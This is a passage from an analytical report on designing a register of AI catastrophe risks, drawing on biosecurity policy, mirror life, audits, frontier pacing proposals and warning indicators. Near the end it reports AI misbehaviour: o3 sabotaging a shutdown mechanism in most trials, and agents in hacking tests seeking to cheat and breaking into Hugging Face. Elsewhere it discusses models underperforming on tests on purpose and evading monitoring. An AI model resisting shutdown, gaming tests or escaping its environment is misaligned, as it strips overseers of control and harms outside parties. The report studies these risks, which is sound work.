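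The US government wrote a stricter policy in 2024, and universities had prepared to follow it from May 6, 2025. An executive order replaced it just before that date, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains. The order allowed 120 days for a new policy, but the United States Government (2026) did not issue one until July 20, 2026, more than 14 months after the order.

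The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This covers work that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of one of seven results, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment. An independent body must review any project that might fall into this category before an agency can fund it. A researcher who discovers that a funded project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop and report it within 24 hours. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue their own guidance, and the earlier suspension of funding continues until the new system is ready.

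Two features of the policy matter for a register of unlikely catastrophes. Its definition of "potential" leaves out results that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely, which are the cases such a register exists to record. It also exempts most purely computational work, including the use of software to design a new biological agent, until someone plans to make the agent. A design on a computer cannot infect anyone, and a ban could obstruct vaccine research. But the policy also counts the spread of dangerous information as a possible harm, which is hard to reconcile with this exemption. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that a government group will monitor AI in biology instead.

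Scientists disagree about how the policy will work. Lipsitch says it could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, while the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thinks its aim is to discourage infectious disease research in general (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

The government enforces biosecurity rules mainly by attaching conditions to research grants. This would have little effect on the leading AI developers because they rely on private money. Similar rules for AI would need a law, or conditions on something the companies need, such as government contracts or access to chips.

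### The mirror life warning

In December 2024, 38 biologists warned that mirror bacteria, which nobody could yet make, could cause a catastrophe. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but cells overwhelmingly use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. According to Zimmer (2024) in the New York Times, the scientists thought someone could create one within a few decades. They helped produce a 299-page technical report and called for a ban on research that could lead to mirror bacteria.

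The argument against creating mirror bacteria started from what biologists know about ordinary bacteria, so it did not need any past cases. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) explains the main steps. Antibodies would not work against a mirror bacterium, and the immune systems of crops, livestock and wild animals might fail too. Antibiotics might be useless, and the viruses and other microbes that prey on bacteria might not recognise the mirror bacterium. It could then multiply with little to stop it.

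A mirror bacterium might not find enough food, since many nutrients would have the wrong form. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* replies that a population without predators might grow even when nutrients are scarce, and that someone could engineer the bacterium to use more of them.

Some of the authors had worked towards mirror life themselves, including Kate Adamala, who told Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that it was possible to list everything needed to build a mirror cell. They gave up this work, and Ireland reports that no group is known to be pursuing it. Funders reacted too. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation refuses to fund the creation of mirror organisms, according to Particle News' *scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*. In 2019, by contrast, the US National Science Foundation awarded two related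 grants worth nearly $4 million.

The dispute is now mostly about where research should stop. Mirror versions of single molecules could make good drugs, partly because they last longer in the body, but they are also steps towards a mirror cell. *Mirror Life* (2025) describes a debate in Nature over whether to restrict this earlier-stage research. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could lead to stronger government action. In March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisers warned that laboratories had already built enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material. The US policy of July 2026 included creating mirror organisms in its funding ban, 19 months after the warning of December 2024.

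There has also been some progress on defence. Nield (2026) reported in November in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that it may now be possible to detect mirror life. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in the RAND study *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that countries have to act before the first organism exists, because containment might be impossible once it does. They expect few reliable warning signs.

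Experts think mirror life is 10 to 30 years away, so a register like Britain's, which scores likelihood over the next five years, would give it the lowest likelihood score. By the time the score rose, it might be too late for prevention. An AI register should therefore also record when prevention would stop working, and some entries should get attention because that date is near, even if the harm is still far off.

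The AI equivalent would be for developers to agree to rule out a dangerous kind of system before anyone can build it. AI researchers have signed open letters asking for a slower pace, but companies have kept releasing more capable models. Giving up mirror life was much easier because few laboratories were involved, nobody was selling a product, and it is fairly clear what counts as a living mirror cell. An AI agreement would have the best chance if it covered something with little commercial value, such as an agent designed to copy itself across the internet and resist removal.

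### What a public entry should leave out

An information hazard is true information that could cause harm if it spreads, or help someone cause harm. The bird flu papers were an early test of how to handle one. A US advisory board first asked the journals to leave out important details, then changed its mind, and the journals published both papers in full in 2012.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Kalra and colleagues call it "infeasible and destabilizing" for mirror life, because the materials are available worldwide and rival countries would suspect each other. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) wanted the government to publish its reviews of dangerous experiments before the work began, while being careful about how the results were published. In *Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base*, Fady,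 Winthrope and colleagues (2026) listed open questions about mirror life, but included only those that scientists could answer without making mirror life easier to create.

A register can do something similar by splitting each sensitive entry in two. For the attack on power and water, the split might look like this:

| Field | Public entry | Restricted entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Which services stop, for how long, and who is harmed | The steps of the attack in detail |
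| Likelihood | The range, the estimators and their method | Test results that reveal a weakness |
| Barriers | The kinds of barrier, and when someone last tested them | Faults that nobody has fixed |
| Precedent | That a near miss happened, and how it ended | How the attackers got in |

An outside reviewer should read both versions and publicly confirm that the summary is not misleading. Someone also needs to read all the public entries together. One entry might mention that a region's utilities have no manual backup, and another that they all use the same software. Each fact seems harmless alone, but an attacker who reads both knows where to start.

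Leaks about AI are more dangerous than leaks about biology in that they can be used sooner. Someone who reads how to alter a virus still has months of difficult laboratory work to do, whereas a method for getting past a model's safeguards may work within minutes. But a developer can often fix the flaw, after which publishing the details does little harm and helps others. Restrictions on AI entries should therefore have an expiry date. An expiry date does not work for a model whose weights are already public, because the developer cannot force anyone to install the fix.

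### Checking orders and customers

Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily. In 2024, the US government told researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen, but the 2025 executive order called for revising those rules. The open letter that AI company leaders signed in June 2026 asked lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping mandatory.

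Screening has gaps. A customer can look for a supplier that does not screen, and the software may miss a dangerous sequence that differs from known ones.

AI companies already use similar checks. They filter requests about weapons, and OpenAI requires some organisations to verify their identity before using certain models. The Federation of American Scientists recommends going further for high-risk uses such as biological design, with independent reviews, audit logs and approval rules that depend on the risk.

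The number of requests is a bigger problem for screening AI conversations than for screening DNA orders. Suppose a company's models handle 100 million conversations a day, and ten are serious attempts to get help with a weapon. A filter that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 would produce about 100,000 false alarms a day. Staff could not read them all, so the company would have to rely on more software or combine the flags with other evidence about the user. If people run a model on their own computers, the developer never sees their requests.

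The United States also keeps a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins that laboratories must register to hold. Such lists are easy to follow, but they cannot include an organism that nobody has thought of. The 2026 policy on research funding describes itself as a move from using lists to judging each project's risk. This approach can cover something new, such as a mirror bacterium, but two reviewers may judge the same project differently.

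Much like a list, California's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations is simple to apply but misses small models with dangerous skills. The alternative is to test what a model can do, and developers already run such tests. A sensible rule would require these tests for models above the threshold and let regulators add smaller models when there is evidence of danger.

### A treaty without inspectors

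The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Unlike the main nuclear treaties, it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

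Countries spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Inspection is difficult because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same equipment. Counting material does not help much, since a tiny sample of bacteria can grow into a large stock within days. Members are supposed to declare relevant laboratories and activities every year, but many do not, and nobody routinely checks the declarations.

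No comparable treaty bans a class of AI systems. The closest equivalent to the yearly declarations is the safety framework a developer publishes about itself. A ban on AI would have the same basic problem as the Convention, because one data centre can train both a medical model and a hacking model. Hidden copies of a model would be even harder to find than a small weapons laboratory, though inspectors could count the chips used for training.

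The Convention still has some value. Governments no longer openly defend having biological weapons, so a country that wants them has to hide the work and risk exposure. Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States commit clearly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so. An AI treaty without inspection could establish a similar norm, but a register should not list it as a barrier that reliably stops a determined government.

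### Biosecurity's own weak record

Biosecurity controls have often failed, so critics can reasonably ask why AI should copy the field. Rozell cites a study that put the chance of a laboratory escape going unnoticed at 5 to 15 percent, and an investigation that found American accident records incomplete and hard for the public to obtain. The 2026 policy still relies on researchers to declare whether their own work is dangerous. Each year, reviewers may audit up to 25 percent of the declarations that work is not dangerous. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow its rules.

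As far as anyone knows, nobody has caused a pandemic with an engineered pathogen, but that is weak evidence that the controls work. Perhaps very few people have tried, or the work was too difficult for them. If the difficulty protected us, AI could remove that protection while every official control stayed in place. Counts of how many suspicious DNA orders suppliers refused and how many test orders got through would be more informative. AI companies could publish the two equivalent figures for their filters.

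Some controls have worked quickly. According to Reason (2025), the main US funder of medical research stopped considering new grants for dangerous gain-of-function work two days after the executive order. The mirror life researchers gave up their plans though no law required them to. But these controls worked on scientists who needed grants or cared about the danger, and they would not have stopped someone who wanted to cause a pandemic.

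## What must a mitigation theory say, and how is it tested?

A mitigation theory has to be specific enough for a reader to notice gaps, for example that a condition on research grants would not stop a terrorist. "Utilities will improve their cybersecurity" is too vague, because no result could show that it was wrong.

A usable theory has eight parts. The table shows them for one measure, training utility staff to run pumps and substations by hand. The figures are invented.

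| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Step interrupted | The supply has stopped, but the outage is not yet a long one |
| Measure | Two days of practice a year for every shift |
| Who must act | Utilities train their staff, and the energy department pays and checks |
| Expected reduction | Half as many failures to restore the supply because of poor preparation |
| Assumptions | Staff can reach the sites, the equipment still has manual controls, and the gauges are accurate |
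| Signs of failure | In surprise exercises, more than one shift in ten needs over a day to restore the supply |
| Cost | $2 million over two years |
| Risk created | A mistake during practice could cut off customers |

The owner should decide what would count as failure before anyone runs a test. Otherwise, a utility that takes 30 hours to restore its water can call the exercise a useful learning experience and change nothing.

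### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three places to act. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start. Response stops it from growing into a global one, and resilience helps humanity survive and recover if it does. The probability of extinction from a given risk is then:

> p = c × g × e

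Here c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe then leads to extinction. If these are 10, 20 and 5 percent, p is 0.1 percent.

Halving any of the three factors halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which one people can halve the most times with the same money. Comparing reductions in percentage points would be misleading, because in this example cutting c by four points lowers p by 40 percent, while the same cut to e lowers it by 80 percent.

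Sometimes one layer has almost no chance of working. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage is almost certain to be global, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. When all three layers have a decent chance of working, the cheapest improvements to each run out, so a large enough budget should cover all three, though a small budget may be better spent on one.

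The way a harm grows also affects where a barrier should go. Some harms grow in one big step, such as a faulty update that reaches every customer of an AI model at once. A developer can put a barrier at that step by sending the update to 1 percent of customers first. Other harms, such as epidemics, grow in many small steps, so early detection and a quick reaction matter more. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that the emergency must not disable the response to it. For example, a utility should not keep its only plan for a power cut on a computer.

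Most registers need to cover more than extinction. A measure that helps humanity recover from a global disaster does nothing for people who die in a regional one, whereas prevention reduces the harm from both. A register should therefore apply the three layers to the specific harm in each scenario, with "resilience" meaning that people can cope and recover while services are down.

### Bow-tie diagrams

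Safety engineers often draw these layers as a bow-tie. The knot in the middle represents the moment when people lose control of a hazard. Causes are on the left, separated from the knot by preventive barriers. Consequences are on the right, separated from the knot by barriers that limit the harm. The left half works like a fault tree and the right half like an event tree.

In the utility attack, the knot is the moment when staff can no longer control the pumps and substations from the control room.

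| Cause | Barrier before control is lost | Barrier after control is lost | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers use a stolen password | A second login check | Staff run equipment by hand | A long outage |
| An AI model finds a software flaw | Prompt repairs, and no needless connection to the internet | Generators at hospitals | Deaths of patients |
| A supplier sends a faulty update | A trial at one site first | Stored water and tankers | Disease from unsafe water |

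Any cause can lead to any of the consequences, so the left and right halves of a row are not paired. The faulty update is not an attack and would have its own entry in the register, but drawing it here shows that the two scenarios share everything on the right.

The main weakness of a bow-tie diagram is that it shows each barrier as a separate box, even if the same event could defeat several. Someone has to check what each barrier needs to work, such as electricity, telephones or a particular supplier.

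### A completed entry

The entry below covers the attack on power and water. All its estimates are illustrative.

The starting likelihood is the 2 percent from the earlier event tree. Out of every 100 break-ins in that tree, staff catch 60 in time, 32 cause an outage of up to a day, and 8 cause a longer one.

The plan has four measures:

1. Utilities repair software flaws and remove unnecessary remote access. This cuts the chance of a break-in from 25 to 15 percent.
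2. They monitor their systems day and night, which halves the number of break-ins that staff miss.
3. They train staff to work by hand, which halves the number of failed restorations.
4. Hospitals and local authorities store water and install generators, which halves the deaths in a long outage from 120 to 60.

Multiplying the effects of the first three gives 2 percent × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.3 percent. But monitoring and manual work rely on the same digital sensors. Suppose that in 5 of the 8 long outages, the attackers had falsified the sensor readings. The monitoring software would raise no alarm, and staff at the pumps would not know the true pressure in the pipes. Better monitoring and more practice would not help in those five cases, but they would reduce the other three to 0.75, leaving 5.75 long outages per 100 break-ins. The residual likelihood is 15 percent × 5.75 percent, or about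 0.9 percent, three times the first answer.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and date | AI-assisted attack on power and water, December 5, 2026 |
| Hazard | AI models that can find and exploit flaws in utilities' computers |
| Scenario | Attackers break into several utilities, and four million people lose power and water for six days |
| Variations | A one-day outage; an attack during a heatwave; an AI agent that acts without orders |
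| Likelihood | 2 percent by the end of 2028 (range 0.3 to 8 percent), from five named estimators who used an event tree and assumed current safeguards |
| Severity | Long outage: 120 deaths, 300 serious injuries, $700 million. One-day outage: 20 deaths |
| Precedent | Attacks on power in Ukraine (2015) and Poland (2025); no case of the full chain |
| Owner | The energy department, which has a written agreement with the water regulator |
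| Barriers | Repairs and limited access, monitoring, manual operation, stored water and generators; false sensor readings could defeat two of these |
| Mitigation theory | Fewer attackers get in, staff catch more of those who do, and people can cope until staff restore the supply |
| Residual risk | 0.9 percent for a long outage with 60 deaths; 2.5 percent for a one-day outage with 20 deaths |
| Response | Tankers, generator fuel, radios and printed instructions |
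| Links | Military escalation, breakdown of trust, simultaneous failure of AI systems |
| Revision | Next review in June 2027, or after a failed exercise |
| Public version | Leaves out which utilities use the same sensors |

The expected death toll falls from 4 to about 1. The most important assumption is how many of the eight long outages involve false readings. The residual likelihood is 0.4 percent if only one does and 1.1 percent if seven do.

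The calculation also suggests a fifth measure, installing mechanical gauges that are not connected to any computer so that staff can check the sensors. If the gauges dealt with four of the five shared failures, the residual likelihood would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent. By themselves, the gauges would cut the original 2 percent to 1 percent, while training alone would cut it only to 1.6 percent. But a planner who looked at each barrier separately would probably buy the training first.

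### Pacing frontier development

Real proposals seldom include all eight parts. In November 2026 the leaders of two rival companies proposed limits on AI development but gave different arguments for how the limits would prevent a catastrophe.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI, and that they now need to slow down enough to build it safely. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is especially concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. The proposed remedy is a law requiring companies to wait before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. The wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The law would also block the training or use of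 models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities.

Anthropic has started with a shorter wait. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, for the first 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use the model for research into more capable models, though safety and security teams can use it. It also postponed training its next model from November until at least January, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

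OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the reasoning that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond our control if it were far beyond our understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

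The waiting period applies after a company has trained a model, while OpenAI's limits apply before a company goes past a given level of ability. Both depend on what people do with the time, because a developer that waits 60 days and learns nothing has only postponed the danger.

If pacing delays a catastrophe from month 23 to month 25, its likelihood in a register with a two-year horizon falls even though nobody is safer. Entries that rely on pacing should also give a likelihood for each generation of models, or for a period much longer than the delay.

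No evidence yet shows that a wait of any particular length would prevent a catastrophe, but developers could test part of the theory with their own records. For each past model, they could count the days from the end of training to the discovery of each serious fault. If staff found 5 of 20 faults within 14 days and 15 within 60, they would have found a quarter of them during a two-week wait and three quarters during a two-month wait. Faults found only through customer use would need a separate count, since a longer wait inside the company would not reveal them.

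A limit also needs a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Lower is better, and "loss" is the logarithm of perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks it is a good candidate for one of several measures. He notes that publishing the figures put OpenAI at a real disadvantage, since competitors can now see where it stands.

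Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the details:

- **It misses later training.** After pretraining, developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and a lower score too (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would stop the weaker model first.
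- **Companies could cheat.** They could change how they train a model so that its loss looked worse while its abilities stayed the same.
- **It could make AI more dangerous.** Companies might do more reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that a model will behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

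The third point belongs in the "risk created" field of any entry that relies on such a limit. Kaplan would also track a model's abilities after all its training, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These seem closer to the danger but are probably harder to measure consistently across companies.

Many critics object to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks OpenAI's evolving limits amount to no limits. That seems fair if each company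 decides when its own safeguards are sufficient, but too harsh if an outside body does.

Amodei accepts part of this criticism. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes a warning that "the defection of one company" would be enough to put the public at risk. A law could bind every American developer, but not Chinese ones, so Amodei proposes combining the rules with tighter chip export controls and better protection for model weights. According to Parekh, American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Several 90-day waits could use up that lead unless the export controls also slowed China down. The theory therefore depends heavily on export controls, which do not make any particular model safer.

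### Outside testing and audits

A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to interpret worrying test results generously. Outside testers lack this incentive, so they may find dangers that the developer missed or played down. A complete theory of how outside testing reduces harm must also include someone with the power to act on what the testers find.

Under Amodei's proposal, companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would then test the model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and the government could block its release or its use inside the company. Evaluators would also work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees, an idea that Parekh traces to bank supervision.

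An audit entry should count how many serious findings the developer fixed and how long the fixes took, because finding a problem does not ensure that it gets fixed. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 although its supervisors had identified some of its weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix those problems quickly.

Some evidence suggests that good access helps auditors. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send it questions. Four teams and one model are a small sample, and the researchers had planted the objective, but this kind of exercise is a good way to test auditors as well as models.

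The most serious difficulty is that a test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. A model may pass because the testers didn't ask in the right way, or because it did badly on purpose. Such a pass can do harm if it persuades a utility or a ministry to give the model more authority. A government with the power to block models could also use it to favour its allies. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, and courts would have to be able to enforce it.

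### Hardening infrastructure

The theory is that attackers cannot exploit flaws that utilities have already fixed, and that an attack does less harm if people can manage without computers. Unlike a limit on frontier models, these measures work no matter who built the attacker's AI or where they live.

AI can help with the repairs. Parekh reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, with its own models doing much of the searching. Such counts don't measure how much harder it became to break in. Suppose a utility has 20 flaws that would each let attackers in, and attackers have a 5 percent chance of finding each one. They then have a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, chance of finding at least one. If the utility fixes ten of the flaws, the chance is still 40 percent. A better measure is how often hired attackers can get in before and after the repairs.

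Manual operation has stronger evidence. In December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the control systems of three power companies. Staff drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, and most customers had electricity again within about six hours. This is one of the few real tests of the measure. However, the attack was much smaller than the one in the example entry and did not also cut off water. A highly automated utility may also have fewer people who know how to restore service by hand.

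Hardening is expensive and slow because some industrial equipment is decades old and its makers no longer repair the software. Utilities may also neglect it because they pay for the work while their customers get most of the benefit. Rules or subsidies may be necessary, and the entry should name who must provide them.

### Institutional checks on power

Institutional checks give soldiers, police officers and officials the right and the opportunity to refuse to help with a seizure of power. Such checks could include requiring several institutions to approve any use of AI for arrests or surveillance, keeping human officials in posts where they can stop an unlawful order, and giving courts access to records of what the AI systems did.

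South Korea's brief period of martial law in 2024 offers some support. On the night of December 3, the president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, 190 members got in and voted to end martial law, and the president gave way about six hours after declaring it. The law gave parliament the power to overrule him, but the vote also depended on the troops not preventing it. If AI-controlled drones had guarded the building, the check provided by the soldiers' restraint might have been missing.

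One could instead design the AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. But the systems would have to judge what is lawful, and they might refuse a lawful order during an emergency. A measure meant to prevent a seizure of power could therefore make AI harder to control. Requiring human approval at a few critical points avoids some of these problems but slows the response.

People taking over a government can first remove the checks meant to stop them. They might replace judges, declare an emergency or change the approval rules, perhaps with public support. Checks therefore work better when different groups control them. OpenAI argues that commercial competition helps prevent concentration of power, which is a reason to be careful with pacing rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow.

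### Exercises, trials and independent challenge

Planners can test the individual steps of these theories without waiting for a catastrophe. For the utility entry, they could disconnect the control room without warning, under safe conditions, and measure how long staff take to restore the supply by hand. If 30 shifts in a row succeed, the failure rate is probably below about 10 percent, by the rule of three. The same result after a week's notice would be much weaker evidence of how staff would cope at 3 a.m. on a public holiday, because they would have had time to prepare.

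A trial can show whether the training made the difference. Suppose 40 utilities are due to receive it, and the energy department draws lots to choose which 20 go first. Six months later, it holds surprise exercises at all 40. If 8 of the untrained utilities fail and 4 of the trained ones do, the training appears to have halved the failures. But if the training had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 30 percent of the time. The department would need more utilities or repeated exercises before it could rely on the result. Drawing lots has little downside, since the other utilities will get the training later anyway.

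The same design could test AI safeguards. A company could use a new monitoring system on half of its agents, plant the same faults in both groups, and compare how many its staff find in each group.

Exercises are weaker evidence about attackers, who will look for whatever the exercise left out. Independent challengers, who do not report to the entry's owner, should look for those gaps too. It helps to tell them that the plan has already failed and ask them to explain how. In the utility entry, they might notice the shared sensors, and that the emergency phone list is on the server that the attackers have just shut down.

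To test institutional checks, challengers could send a simulated unlawful order through a ministry's AI systems and see how far it gets before a person questions it. The ministry would need a way to cancel the order before anyone acted on it.

None of these tests covers the entire chain, so the owner should mark each number in the theory as measured, borrowed from a similar case, or guessed. In the utility example, exercises could measure how often manual operation fails, but the share of attackers who falsify sensor readings would remain a guess.

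### Choosing between measures

A measure that helps a little against many scenarios can be a better use of money than one aimed at the top-ranked scenario. Suppose a register has five scenarios with the following expected deaths, and a government can afford only one of two measures that cost the same. One reduces expected deaths from the first scenario by 20 percent, and the other reduces expected deaths from all five by 8 percent.

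| Scenario | Expected deaths | Deaths prevented by the targeted measure | Deaths prevented by the broad measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 800 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 0 | 640 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 0 | 480 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 0 | 320 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0 | 160 |
| Total | 30,000 | 2,000 | 2,400 |

The broad measure prevents more deaths, although it is less than half as effective against the top scenario. Its benefit also depends less on the probability of that scenario, which is the least certain number. If the top scenario is ten times less likely than estimated, the targeted measure prevents only 200 deaths, while the broad one still prevents 1,680. If it is ten times more likely, the targeted measure prevents 20,000 deaths and the broad one 9,600.

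Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend looking for measures that reduce whole classes of risk, and for conditions that weaken many defences at once, such as poor international cooperation. They leave open whether this does more good than working on specific risks. Practising working without computers is a promising broad measure for the eight AI catastrophes. It helps after a cyberattack, a simultaneous AI failure or an escape by AI agents, and it keeps some people in a position to refuse orders. It would do little against a biological attack, for which DNA screening is much more relevant.

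Prevention has a similar advantage within a single entry. In the utility example, the expected toll of 4 deaths comes from short outages (1.6) and long ones (2.4). Halving the number of break-ins would prevent 2 of these deaths, because it reduces both kinds of outage. Halving the deaths in long outages would prevent only 1.2. But if the second measure cost half as much as the first, it would prevent more deaths per dollar.

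People can easily exaggerate the benefits of broad measures, because such measures seem to help with everything. Nobody can test "better coordination", for example, until someone says who will coordinate what. The theory should therefore give a reduction in risk, with a reason, for each scenario it claims to affect, and count zero where there is no reason. It should also subtract any harm, so if a surveillance programme made a lasting tyranny more likely, the entry for tyranny should include that increase.

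## When should new evidence change an entry?

AI models and their safeguards change quickly, so an estimate from January may be badly out of date by July. But if estimators react to every headline, their estimates will mostly reflect news coverage. They should decide in advance which evidence would matter and what people will do when it appears.

### Choosing warning signs

During the Cold War, American intelligence analysts listed signs that would come before an attack, such as troop movements, and watched for them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, applies this method to AI. It distinguishes an "indicator", a behaviour worth watching for, from an "indication", a documented case of it.

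One proposal lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a goal that fits the training tasks but not new situations, and a gradual loss of safe behaviour. Warning levels run from 0 to 5. At level 1, these behaviours appear only in research. At level 2, isolated incidents occur in products, and at level 3 they form a consistent pattern. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, people can no longer correct the system.

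The think tank says all seven behaviours have already appeared, so we would learn little from one more case and more from how often a behaviour occurs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. The people maintaining a register could track whether that share rises or falls in new models.

The warning levels also have no actions attached, so reaching level 3 does not oblige anyone to do anything. An entry on loss of control could fill that gap like this:

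| Warning sign | What happens next |
|---|---|
| An agent reaches the internet or another organisation's computers without permission | The developer stops that kind of run the same day, and estimators review the entry within two weeks |
| Agents that should be isolated exchange messages | The developer pauses all runs that share the same software, and outside investigators examine the records |
| Staff take more than an hour to stop an agent in a surprise exercise | Estimators raise the residual risk until staff pass a second exercise |
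| A year passes without any of these, and monitoring is at least as good as before | Estimators lower the likelihood |

Many alerts will be false, so the cost of acting matters. If stopping a run costs $50,000 and an escape would cost $20 million on average, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of an escape is above 0.25 percent.

A register should also require someone to announce, by a set deadline, whether a sign has appeared. OpenAI's safety framework has a "Critical" threshold for dangerous abilities, but when a journalist asked whether the model behind the July 2026 break-in had reached it, the company did not respond that day, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

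### What one near miss should do to a probability

Suppose estimators think there is a 20 percent chance that the yearly risk of a catastrophic escape by AI agents is 10 percent, and an 80 percent chance that it is 1 percent. The average risk is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.8 percent.

Then some agents escape, but the incident ends before they do severe harm. The estimators had judged that a near miss like this would have a 40 percent chance of happening in a year if the risk is high, and a 10 percent chance if it is low. Bayes' rule tells them to multiply each starting probability by the chance of what they saw:

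> Higher risk: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08
>
> Lower risk: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

The two results are equal, so each level of risk now has a probability of 50 percent. The average risk almost doubles, to 5.5 percent.

A year without a near miss should lower the estimate. Such a year has a 60 percent chance of occurring if the risk is high and a 90 percent chance if it is low, so seeing one lowers the average estimate to 2.3 percent. Estimators who react to incidents but ignore quiet years will overestimate the risk.

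The near miss raised the estimate because it was four times as likely under the higher risk as under the lower one. That ratio depends on how the incident ended. If a planned barrier stopped the agents within minutes, the defences worked, and such an incident might be only half as likely under the higher risk as under the lower one. The average would then fall to 2.0 percent. If the agents stopped by luck, the ratio should be well above one. It helps to record which barriers remained, as with false nuclear alarms.

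Estimators can easily count the same evidence twice. Two reports about one incident still describe only one near miss, and an estimator who applied the factor of four for each report would wrongly get 8.2 percent. Better monitoring also reveals more near misses, so estimators should ask whether anyone would have noticed this one a year earlier.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents looked for ways to cheat, and some reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

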